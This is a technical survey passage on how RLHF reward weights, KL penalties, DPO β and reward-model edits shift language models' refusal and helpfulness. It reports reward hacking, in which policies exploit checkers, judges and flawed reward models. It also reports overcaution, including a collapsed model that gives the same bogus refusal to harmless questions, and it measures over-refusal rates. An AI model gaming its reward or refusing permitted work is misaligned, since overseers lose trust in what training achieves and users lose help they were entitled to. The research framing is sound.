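These thresholds are approximate because Huang and colleagues tested only five weights. The first lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the second between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the harmlessness weight from 0.50 to 0.55 might or might not flip the response about neo-Nazis.

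The model's responses to a third request, for illegal ways to express anti-immigration sentiments, changed more gradually. It refused only at a weight of 0.75, but its answers became shorter before that. At 0 it gave a paragraph of suggestions (all of them legal), at 0.25 it mentioned social media, and at 0.5 it wrote only "You could start a blog." A test that recorded only refusals would have found no change between 0 and 0.5.

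Human reviewers also judged responses to a set of malicious questions and a set of ordinary requests for help.

| Harmlessness weight | Harmless responses to malicious questions | Helpful responses to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 34% |
| 1 | 100% | 23% |

For the second row, the paper lists a helpfulness weight of 0.50, which is probably a misprint for 0.75.

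Raising the harmlessness weight from 0.75 to 1 had no measurable safety benefit on these questions and made the model less helpful. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the harmless share by 34 points. If the thresholds in that range are evenly spread, lowering the weight by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.45, would lower the harmless share by about 7 points. The drop would be the full 34 points if the thresholds are all just below 0.5, and zero if they are all near 0.25. The table is consistent with all three possibilities.

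The specific weights don't carry over to a trained policy, because learning to refuse one request can make the model refuse others. But different requests probably still have different thresholds, as the theory predicts.

### Answers between refusal and compliance

Behavior is more likely to change gradually if the model can give an intermediate response that does fairly well on both goals. In a simple example from *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward is $1-y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other is $1-(1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. With equal weights and no KL penalty, the best response is 0.5, which earns 0.75 on each reward.

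With a weight of $w$ on the first reward and $1-w$ on the second, the best response is $1-w$, so moving $w$ from 0.50 to 0.55 shifts it only from 0.50 to 0.45. If the model could choose only 0 or 1, the best response would jump from 1 to 0 as $w$ passed 0.5. In a chat model, a compromise such as a refusal that comes with a safe alternative can be the best outcome, although the paper uses this example to criticize mediocre compromises.

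*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives example responses from two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained directly on preference pairs, in the style of DPO, with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user requested an explicit sex scene, the version with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. The version with a weight of 0.5 also refused, but it offered to write a romantic scene about the characters and atmosphere instead, which is more useful to most people.

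The other user had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended that nothing had happened. Both models' advice was to apologize, listen, take responsibility and be more careful. Chen and colleagues describe the answer at 0.8 as more cautious and emotionally supportive, and the one at 0.5 as more like friendly coaching. The answer at 0.5 also included the statement that accidentally kicking someone is "never the right thing to do," which is odd because the user didn't choose to do it.

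Changing the weight affected little besides tone on a harmless request, which is reassuring. But the comparison uses only one response from one trained model per weight, so even the difference in tone could be due to chance.

The same nominal weights can also produce different behavior under different algorithms. Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts with the weighted sum of the two goals' gradients, then adds a correction toward whichever goal would otherwise improve least. In a summarization run with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the uncapped correction heavily favored the goal with the smaller weight. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each goal's part in the correction at its nominal weight.

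GPT-5.1 compared responses from models trained this way with responses from models trained by two simpler methods at the same weights. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it preferred the first group's responses in 53% to 77% of cases, depending on the base model and the simpler method. At 0.5, the range was 47% to 71%. A developer who switches algorithms therefore has to repeat the sweep, even if the weights stay the same.

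### How fine the sweeps are

Chen and colleagues tested helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. These steps of 0.15 are similar to those in *Safe RLHF* when measured by the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight, although they look much finer. Going from weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.35 nearly doubles the ratio, from 1 to 1.86.

| Source | What the weights apply to | Smallest change in the ratio |
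|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Choice of tokens, without training | × 3 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Training of the policy | × 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Training of the policy | × 1.86 |
| Bai and colleagues | Training of the reward model | × 1.33 |

Bai and colleagues tested the smallest change, from 3 to 4, but they varied the harmlessness weight in a reward model's loss and did not train a policy at each value. Larger reward models were less sensitive. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Policies might follow the same pattern, but they didn't test that.

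None of these sweeps can show what a 10% change does, so a developer has to test this on their own recipe. A coarse sweep like Chen and colleagues' is a sensible start because it shows roughly where behavior changes fastest. The developer can then test weights close to the planned one, such as 0.45, 0.475, 0.525 and 0.55 for a planned safety weight of 0.50.

Running each of the five settings seven times, enough to detect a 5-point shift when the standard deviation is 3 points, would take 35 runs. A developer could instead compare 0.45 with 0.55 first, which takes 14 runs, and test the settings in between only if the results differ. This would miss a behavior that rises and then falls within the range, but that is less likely over such a short distance. It would also miss changes on individual prompts that go in opposite directions and cancel out, unless the developer compares the results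 prompt by prompt.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

A weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other. In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, called safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. More serious violations of the safety policy reduce the reward more, and safe responses earn more reward the more helpful they are. A refusal can earn some credit for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and suggests a safe alternative.

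Suppose a user asks a question that could have a dangerous use, and the model has three possible responses:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General answer without dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Full answer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The general answer's score is clearly higher than the full answer's when the scores are combined as a product. With a weighted sum, it is higher only if the safety weight is above one third.

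Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores also helps when a grader rates a good answer to a safe request as slightly unsafe. Suppose the answer scores 0.9 on both, while a refusal scores 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness. With a weighted sum, the refusal gets the higher reward once the safety weight exceeds 0.89. With the product, the answer gets 0.81 and the refusal gets 0.10.

Multiplying the scores removes the reward weight but not the sensitivity. If the grader raised the full answer's safety score in the table from 0.2 to 0.65, the full answer would have a higher product than the general one. Squaring the safety score before multiplying would have much the same effect as doubling its weight, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With this kind of recipe, the tester should vary the severity scale and the grader's instructions instead of the weight.

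### Choosing the test prompts

A test of the balance needs at least three kinds of prompt. Clearly harmful requests measure harmful compliance, the share of such requests that the model fulfills. Some should be direct and others disguised as jailbreaks, because results can differ greatly between the two. Human reviewers found that the *Safe RLHF* model correctly refused 179 of the 200 directly harmful prompts in XSTest. On Pandit and colleagues' jailbreaks, it responded safely to only 22 of 120. An automatic cost model scored the jailbreaks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

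Researchers measure over-refusal with safe requests that sound alarming, such as the 250 in XSTest. In another example, from Pandit and colleagues' data, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The original cost model gave a harmless reply to this question a high harm score, apparently because of its wording.

Borderline requests are the most likely to reveal a small change, because refusal rates are most sensitive where the model refuses only some of the time. The developer can find these requests by sampling 20 responses to each prompt in a large pool and keeping the prompts that the current model refuses between 20% and 80% of the time. The developer should then draw fresh responses for the actual measurement, since some prompts will have landed in that range by chance. The developer should also write down the desired response to each prompt in advance, because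 otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the refusal rate is an improvement.

A smaller set of ordinary requests, like the one about the classmate, can reveal changes in tone. The scoring for all of these prompts should distinguish a flat refusal, a refusal with an alternative, a partial answer and a full answer. A tester who used only two categories would miss both the offer of a romantic scene and the shrinking answers about immigration.

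Results should report harmful compliance and over-refusal together, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing every request, including safe ones, and on the second by answering every request, including harmful ones.

Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one score hides the trade-off between them and introduces another weight. Pandit and colleagues' XSTest score gives 70% of the weight to safe prompts and 30% to harmful ones, so a model that answers everything would score 0.7 and one that refuses everything would score 0.3. By human judgment, the *Safe RLHF* model scored 0.89 and the newer model 0.92. The separate rates are more informative, showing that over-refusal fell only from 11.6% to 10.0%, while harmful compliance fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. Overall win rates also hide the trade-off, since they depend on how the judge weighs the two. Chen and colleagues' judge,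 for example, was instructed to put harmlessness first.

Measuring harmful compliance and over-refusal separately lets a developer estimate how a new weight would affect users. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are clearly harmful and 20,000 are safe but sound alarming. If a higher safety weight cuts harmful compliance from 6% to 4% and raises over-refusal from 5% to 8%, the model will fulfill 20 fewer harmful requests a day and refuse 600 more safe ones. Whether that is a good trade may depend on whether the 20 requests are about building weapons or writing insults.

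## Varying the strength of the KL penalty

Reward weights determine which responses training favors, and the KL coefficient β determines how far the policy can move toward them. In published experiments with a lower β, some models hardly changed, some improved, and some gave nearly the same reply to every question.

### What too little and too much penalty look like

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) compares PPO with a simpler new method, in which the policy generates 16 responses to a prompt and trains on the one a reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty added. With the KL coefficient set to zero, one of the paper's models responded to a question about how ice cream machines work with a statement that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards, then repeated itself. It gave the same reply, or a close variant, to almost every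 question written to provoke harm and to some that were not. The reply presumably scored well on the harmful questions, and training spread it to the others.

The researchers measured this kind of collapse by calculating how similar a model's responses to different prompts were. The model trained with no penalty received the highest reward, but its responses became very similar. A coefficient of 0.35 lowered the reward slightly and kept responses almost as varied as before training. Other collapsed models attached apologies to refusals, added platitudes to every answer, or posed as the support team of a large technology company.

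Too strong a penalty is harder to notice because the responses look normal. The policy keeps the reference model's behavior, including its flaws. If the reference model were as harmful as the one *Safe RLHF* started from, a policy kept close to it would remain harmful even with a high safety weight.

A strong penalty can also block improvements from training. In an experiment from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training reduced the share of accepted answers that exploited the checker. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. The penalty held the policy to the base model's mix of real solutions and exploits.

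### Why the same β allows different amounts of drift

β is a price per unit of KL divergence, so the distance a policy moves also depends on what it can earn by moving. Mukobi and colleagues put their rewards on a standard scale, while Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, left theirs unnormalized. Their usual coefficients of 0.2 and 0.05 are therefore prices in different currencies.

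Response length also affects the size of the penalty. In the token-level version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty on each token is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, while the reward usually arrives only once, at the end. Mukobi and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens and Ivison and colleagues to 1,024. If the divergence per token were the same in both studies, a full-length response in Ivison and colleagues' study would accumulate 16 times as much divergence and receive four times the total penalty, even though β was a quarter of the size.

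Training length has a large effect when the penalty is weak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple the divergence.

The choice of KL estimator can also change the result. Training code can't average over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from responses that the policy samples. One estimator is the log-ratio, the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Another is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the inverse of that ratio. Both average to the same KL divergence, so a training log shows about the same value for either, but training with them can change the policy in different ways.

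Suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time, refusing earns 0.5 more reward than answering, and β is 0.1. If training runs to its end point and always samples from the current policy, three implementations give these results:

| How the code applies the penalty | Final refusal rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the log-ratio from the reward | 94% | 1.96 |
| Adds r − 1 − ln r to the loss | 82% | 1.45 |
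| Adds the log-ratio to the loss | approaches 100% | approaches 2.30 |

Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as in PPO, follows the original objective. Many GRPO implementations instead add r − 1 − ln r to the loss. That term's average gradient equals that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which resists large moves more strongly in this example. Adding the log-ratio directly to the loss only adds noise and does not restrain the policy. Because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, the gradient of the log-ratio averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

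For these reasons, developers should report both β and the KL divergence that the policy reached. They should state whether the divergence is per response or per token, which prompts and checkpoint they used to measure it, and in which direction they computed it, since swapping the two models changes the value.

Even a well-measured KL divergence is only a rough guide to behavior. Gao and colleagues warn that a tiny but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially. Suppose that on one prompt in a hundred, a model switches from refusing 99% of the time to answering 99% of the time, and its behavior on the rest doesn't change. The divergence on the affected prompts is about 4.5, but the average over all prompts is only 0.045. Developers should therefore report the divergence separately for harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts.

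Comparisons between training methods are also unreliable. Picking the best of 16 sampled responses produces a KL divergence of only about 1.8, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar improvement.

### Over-optimization and early stopping

Over-optimization happens when a policy's reward keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to measure falls. To study it cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained policies on the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose, peaked and fell. The score fitted the curve

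$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy.

The peak is at $\ln d=a/b-1$, and the shape of the curve around it is always the same. A policy that stops at half the peak's KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum improvement. At twice the peak's divergence it keeps 92%, at four times it keeps 61%, and at about 7.4 times the improvement is gone. Stopping slightly before or after the peak therefore loses little of the improvement. But if divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, a run that takes twice as many steps as it needs to reach the peak loses 39% of the maximum improvement.

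When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty made the score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. At the same KL divergence, penalized policies scored higher on the proxy but not on the gold model, so the proxy overstated their quality more. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

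They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. They also used PPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This slowed the policy's drift even without a KL penalty (β = 0).

A developer who has saved regular checkpoints from runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 can check, without more training, whether β does more than early stopping. They can compare the final model from the 0.1 run with the checkpoint from the 0.05 run that has the closest KL divergence from the reference model. If the two models behave alike, β mainly controls how far training goes, and choosing a checkpoint would give the same result. If one refuses far more safe requests, either β has also affected the direction of the change or the two runs differ by chance.

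Later work has mostly supported the comparison with early stopping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies β on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited its exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Its own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at moderate divergence.

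The choice of reference model can also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a schedule that divided β by the number of the current training round. The schedule beat a fixed β but did worse than resetting the reference model each round. According to the paper, resetting keeps the policy near responses that already worked well, whereas lowering β only loosens its tie to the original model.

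Abilities that the reward doesn't measure can decline long before the reward does. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The best point to stop training therefore depends on which ability the developer measures. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training gave a better trade-off between reward and other abilities than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping.

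### Experiments where β mattered a lot

Mukobi and colleagues changed only β in their PPO runs and recorded the average score from a reward model not used for training. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| β | Gain over no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −2.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −2.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −2.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | −2.24 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | −1.85 |
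| 0.25 | 0.79 | −2.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | −2.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.68 | −2.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | −2.13 |

Raising β tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, improved the reward by only 0.07, but doubling it to 0.2 improved the reward by another 0.92. Each score is an average over 400 responses, so its sampling error is probably around 0.09. That is much too small to explain the 0.92 increase, but it could account for most of the differences between the scores at β values from 0.25 to 0.4.

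The table has one run per value of β, and 37% of the PPO runs in the team's wider search over training settings diverged. Some of the low scores could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because the four runs from β = 0 to β = 0.1 all scored poorly.

The peak at 0.2 may also partly reflect tuning, because the other hyperparameters came from the team's best PPO run, which used β = 0.2. A policy trained with a weaker penalty might have needed a lower learning rate to train stably. The table shows the effect of changing only β in a finished recipe, not the best result possible at each β.

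Ivison and colleagues found that the effect of β depended on the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with β between 0.01 and 0.05, using either a 13-billion-parameter or a 70-billion-parameter reward model. As β shrank, overall performance fell sharply with the smaller reward model but held up better with the larger one, which performed best at a smaller β. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger one.

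Relying on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have misled the researchers. In this benchmark, GPT-4 judges which of two responses is better. The models scored highest on it at the lowest β, but their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the benchmark largely measured success at the training goal. When the researchers trained for three passes through the prompts instead of one, AlpacaEval 2 scores also kept rising, while scores for mathematics and for following precise instructions rose and then fell.

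### Experiments where it hardly mattered

*Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using a version of GRPO. It tested three reward designs with and without the KL penalty. One rewarded only correct answers, one also rewarded brevity, and one added the paper's "self-aligned" reward, which favors answers closely tied to the question. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with length in tokens.

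| Reward | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Length with penalty | Length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4% | 54.0% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 54.1% | 53.3% | 602 | 560 |

Removing the penalty changed average accuracy by less than a point in every case. Response length changed more, by 11% in the second row and 7% in the third. Han and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, each policy follows its dominant reward more closely, which is correctness in the first two rows and the self-aligned reward in the third. With only one result per setting, the differences could also be noise.

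The original β was only 0.001, so there was little penalty to remove. The experiment supports leaving out a very weak penalty on a task with checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about removing a penalty with a β of 0.1 from a chat model that learns from human preferences.

Many developers now leave the penalty out in this kind of training, as in the ZAYA1-8B recipe. Without it, they don't have to run a reference model during training, which simplifies the software, and the policy can move further from its starting point. But a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure whether the model has also become more willing to answer dangerous requests. Developers should test refusals before removing the penalty from a recipe that follows safety training.

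### Does an exploitable reward explain the difference?

One explanation for these mixed results is that β matters most when a reward is easy to exploit. Training can raise a policy's score by exploiting errors in a flawed reward model, and a low β lets the policy drift further from the reference model to do so. A reliable check for correct answers has fewer errors to exploit, so the KL penalty is less necessary.

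The comparison by Ivison and colleagues is good evidence for this because they changed the reward model and kept the policy the same. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can continue much longer with rewards based on verifiable answers than with preference reward models. In the paper's own runs on clinical counseling and creative writing, the preference model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

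But behavior can be insensitive to β even when the reward is exploitable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on scores from a judge that gave no reasoning. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and a stronger judge rated the results poorly. The researchers tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar exploitation at every value. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a study of how models find loopholes in systems of rules, likewise found that a KL penalty made only a marginal difference.

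The explanation could still be correct despite these results if behavior is sensitive to β only within a certain range. Suppose a policy can learn to exploit the reward with a modest change in its behavior. A very large β would prevent that change, and a small one would allow it. In a sweep that covered only small values, the policy would exploit the reward at every setting, and changing β would have almost no effect. A flat curve can therefore come from a reward that is hard to exploit or from one that the policy exploits at every setting. To tell which, the developer needs scores from a judge that was not used in training.

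Exploitation also can't explain the drop in the PPO runs by Mukobi and colleagues, because a policy that exploited its reward model would have earned a higher score from it. The table's scores, which were worst at low β, come from a second reward model, but the researchers found that the two models usually agreed, so the first model's scores were probably low too. They attribute the drop to unstable training. The KL penalty can therefore prevent two failures, and comparing the training reward with an independent measure of quality helps distinguish them. If both are low, training has probably broken down. If only the independent measure is low, the policy has probably exploited the reward.

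### Why β is hard to tune in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic.

In some DPO experiments, β has had little measurable effect. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer physics questions about videos. Its accuracy was 54.2% at β = 0.1, 54.6% at 0.2 and 50.5% at 0.5. With 110 test questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 4.8 points, so even the largest difference could be due to chance.

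When the KL coefficient rose from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on questions that relied on measurements from the video and rose by 5.5 points on questions that relied on outside facts. These two parts of the test have only 49 and 61 questions, so the apparent trade-off is even less certain than the overall result.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater sensitivity in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, varied sharply with β. A value of 0.01 worked fairly well, but the other values tested did much worse, and some left the model scoring lower than it had before training. The training curves and the results on held-out preference data looked similar across these values, so a developer who monitored only those would have missed the problem.

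*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) attributes the difficulty to the data. It cites win rates from an earlier study that trained on two kinds of preference pairs, those with similar rewards for both responses and those with very different rewards.

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rewards | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Very different rewards | 7% | 28% | 31% |

Raising β hurt the first model and helped the second. Most real datasets contain both kinds of pairs, so the best β depends on the mixture. A developer who adds new data may have to tune β again.

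The DPO loss explains how this can happen. Let $m$ be the expression that β multiplies inside the loss, which measures how much the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The strength of the push from each pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

For a pair that the policy orders correctly, with $m=10$, the push is 0.027 at β = 0.1 and 0.003 at β = 0.5. For a pair it orders incorrectly, with $m=-10$, the push is 0.073 at β = 0.1 and 0.497 at β = 0.5. The misordered pair's push is therefore 2.7 times the other's at β = 0.1 and 148 times at β = 0.5.

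A larger β makes training concentrate on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, which helps if those pairs are informative but hurts if their labels are wrong. A smaller β spreads influence more evenly across pairs, which suits data where the differences between responses are subtle. Fan and colleagues developed this explanation for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, but the same math applies to DPO.

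Unlike Fan and colleagues, Liao and colleagues argue that β mostly rescales the updates, and that the important setting is the margin by which the preferred response should win. But in their own formula, β also appears inside the function that determines each preference pair's influence. When pairs pull a network's shared parameters in different directions, changing their relative influence can change the result of training. Fan and colleagues' account therefore seems more convincing, although both groups' experiments show that the margin matters too.

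Several methods try to remove the need for tuning. β-DPO adjusts β to the data during training. Fan and colleagues divide the difference between the two responses' scores by the size of their sum, so β cancels out. Before training, the developer chooses a target margin from the spread of these ratios. Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for pairs with similar rewards and the 97th to 99.9th for pairs with very different ones. Liao and colleagues keep β fixed and adjust the margin for each pair, making it smaller when the preferred response is clearly more relevant to the prompt than the rejected one.

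These methods replace a sensitive setting with others that may be easier to choose. The developer still has to pick a percentile, or the smallest and largest margins allowed, and should test how changing those settings affects behavior.

### Measuring safety directly

Most of the experiments that vary β measure reward or capability, not safety. Ivison and colleagues tested for toxic text and over-refusal, but they plot the effect of β only on mathematics, AlpacaEval 2 and an overall average. Safety is one of six categories in that average, so a six-point fall in safety would lower the average by one point, and an improvement in another category could offset that.

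Mukobi and colleagues came closer with their own training method. They trained models at different coefficients, and GPT-4 rated the models for bias, relevance, avoidance of the question and attempts to game the reward. The combined ratings were good over a wide range of coefficients and worse at the extremes, but the error bars were large. The ratings suggest that small changes in the middle of the range are often safe for that method. But its penalty averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so its coefficients don't carry over to PPO.

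More direct evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may later suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several ways a company could prevent this when customers fine-tune its models, using four harmful training datasets that cover code, law, medicine and security.

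One defense added a KL penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the original safe model as the reference. It was quite effective at preventing broad misalignment, and the models' responses stayed coherent. But because the penalty discourages every change in behavior, harmful or not, it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behavior in the training data and interfered with some harmless tasks. For example, the models did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's.

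The way they computed the penalty probably contributed to this. They measured the KL divergence on the same examples that the model was learning from, so the penalty directly opposed the changes that training was meant to produce. Measuring it on unrelated prompts might interfere less with learning the new task, but it would protect only the kinds of behavior that those prompts cover.

The study's best overall defense was mixing ordinary examples of good behavior into the training data, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the safe model did. Unlike the KL penalty, this allowed the models to learn both the harmless and the narrow tasks.

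Comparing a KL penalty with other defenses shows that the penalty can affect safety, but it doesn't show the effect of small changes to the penalty's coefficient. To measure that effect, a developer would need to do repeated training runs at each of several closely spaced coefficients, and measure misaligned answers to general questions, harmful compliance, over-refusal and success on the intended task at each one. If the developer didn't measure task success, a coefficient that prevented learning would look like the safest choice.

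The protection may also depend on later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite research by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Developers who fine-tune the model again should therefore repeat the safety tests afterward, even if the earlier model passed them.

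## Changing a reward model or the prompts it scores

Retraining a reward model or changing the set of prompts it scores can change the training objective even if every reward weight and the KL coefficient β stay the same. Retraining changes the scores that a weight multiplies, and adding or removing prompts changes how often each score counts. Developers routinely make both changes when new preference data arrives or when someone cleans up a dataset, and neither appears as a changed weight in the configuration file.

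### Two small edits to a 72-billion-parameter recipe

Xu proved that a tiny change in reward can flip an optimal policy when two choices tie, and also tested small changes on a large model. Xu started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles images and text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), and a separate reward model scored each class.

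Xu trained one model with the original recipe. For a second model, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model and kept the other two reward models, the prompts and their proportions the same. For a third, Xu used the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu describes large differences between the first model and each of the others on outside benchmarks of safety and human values. Xu plots the scores without giving numbers in the text, and doesn't explain how the safety reward model was modified or how much this changed the reward.

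This is weak evidence that behavior is sensitive to such edits, because Xu describes only one model per recipe. The appendix lists the training settings but no random seeds or repeated runs, and Xu acknowledges that the theory has not been systematically validated empirically. Both comparisons also share the first model, so a single unlucky run could have produced both differences. Xu did try two software frameworks and found comparable final performance, which is mildly reassuring, but doesn't report how close the results were.

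If the modified reward model did cause the first shift, the modification must have changed the order of the responses or the relative gaps between their scores. The algorithm's group normalization would have cancelled a mere change of scale, because each prompt had only one reward model. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and a recipe with a stronger penalty might react less.

Removing 200 borderline prompts could have a disproportionately large effect. Refusal rates are most sensitive on prompts that the policy refuses only some of the time, and changing its behavior on those prompts can change its behavior on others through shared parameters. Also, if annotators mark one question about medication as unsafe and a similar one as normal, different reward models will score them and may push the policy in opposite directions.

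### What a new random seed does to a reward model

To judge whether an edit to a reward model matters, a developer needs to know how much the model would vary if retrained without the edit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks, producing 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

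The 25 models scored about the same on the usual test but often ranked different replies highest. On comparisons of a chat assistant's replies, the versions with 3 billion parameters agreed with human preferences 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When pairs of these models scored the same 16 replies to a prompt, they gave their highest score to the same reply 55% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 44% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed. Random picks would agree 6% of the time.

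Different picks may be equally good, so these figures don't prove that the resulting policies would behave differently. A second measurement is more worrying. On a summarization task, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored its top summary out of 64 at 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models from other pretraining seeds scored the same summaries only 1.68 points above average. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one reward model.

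The 25 reward models' rankings of a policy's responses diverged further as reinforcement learning trained the policy on one reward model's scores, especially when β was low, as the covariance formula predicts. A developer who lowers β should therefore also expect the choice of reward-model seed to matter more.

### Averaging several reward models

The obvious remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, because their chance errors will partly cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on single reward models and on averages of five, then scored the policies' outputs with a larger reward model. The table shows the scores on the chat task for policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models.

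| β | One reward model | Average over five fine-tuning seeds | Average over five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.1 and above, averaging reward models made almost no difference. At 0.025, the policy improved considerably with averaging but not without it. Averaging over pretraining seeds also made the score less sensitive to β. Halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score by 1.38 with one reward model and by 0.53 with the average.

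Reward models with 3 billion parameters tolerated a lower β much better. The same halving raised the score with or without averaging, from 2.02 to 2.32 for a single model and from 2.20 to 2.55 for the average over pretraining seeds. These results may be too favorable, because the larger reward model that scored the policies was trained on the same preference data. The researchers found more over-optimization when they used PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge.

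Some developers use the median or the lowest score instead of the mean, to be cautious when the models disagree. This can fail because training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model can have a different baseline for that prompt. If three models' baselines are −10, 0 and 10, and their scores otherwise differ by a point or two, the median always comes from the second model and the minimum from the first, so the other models have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores for each pair of responses toward a sum of zero.

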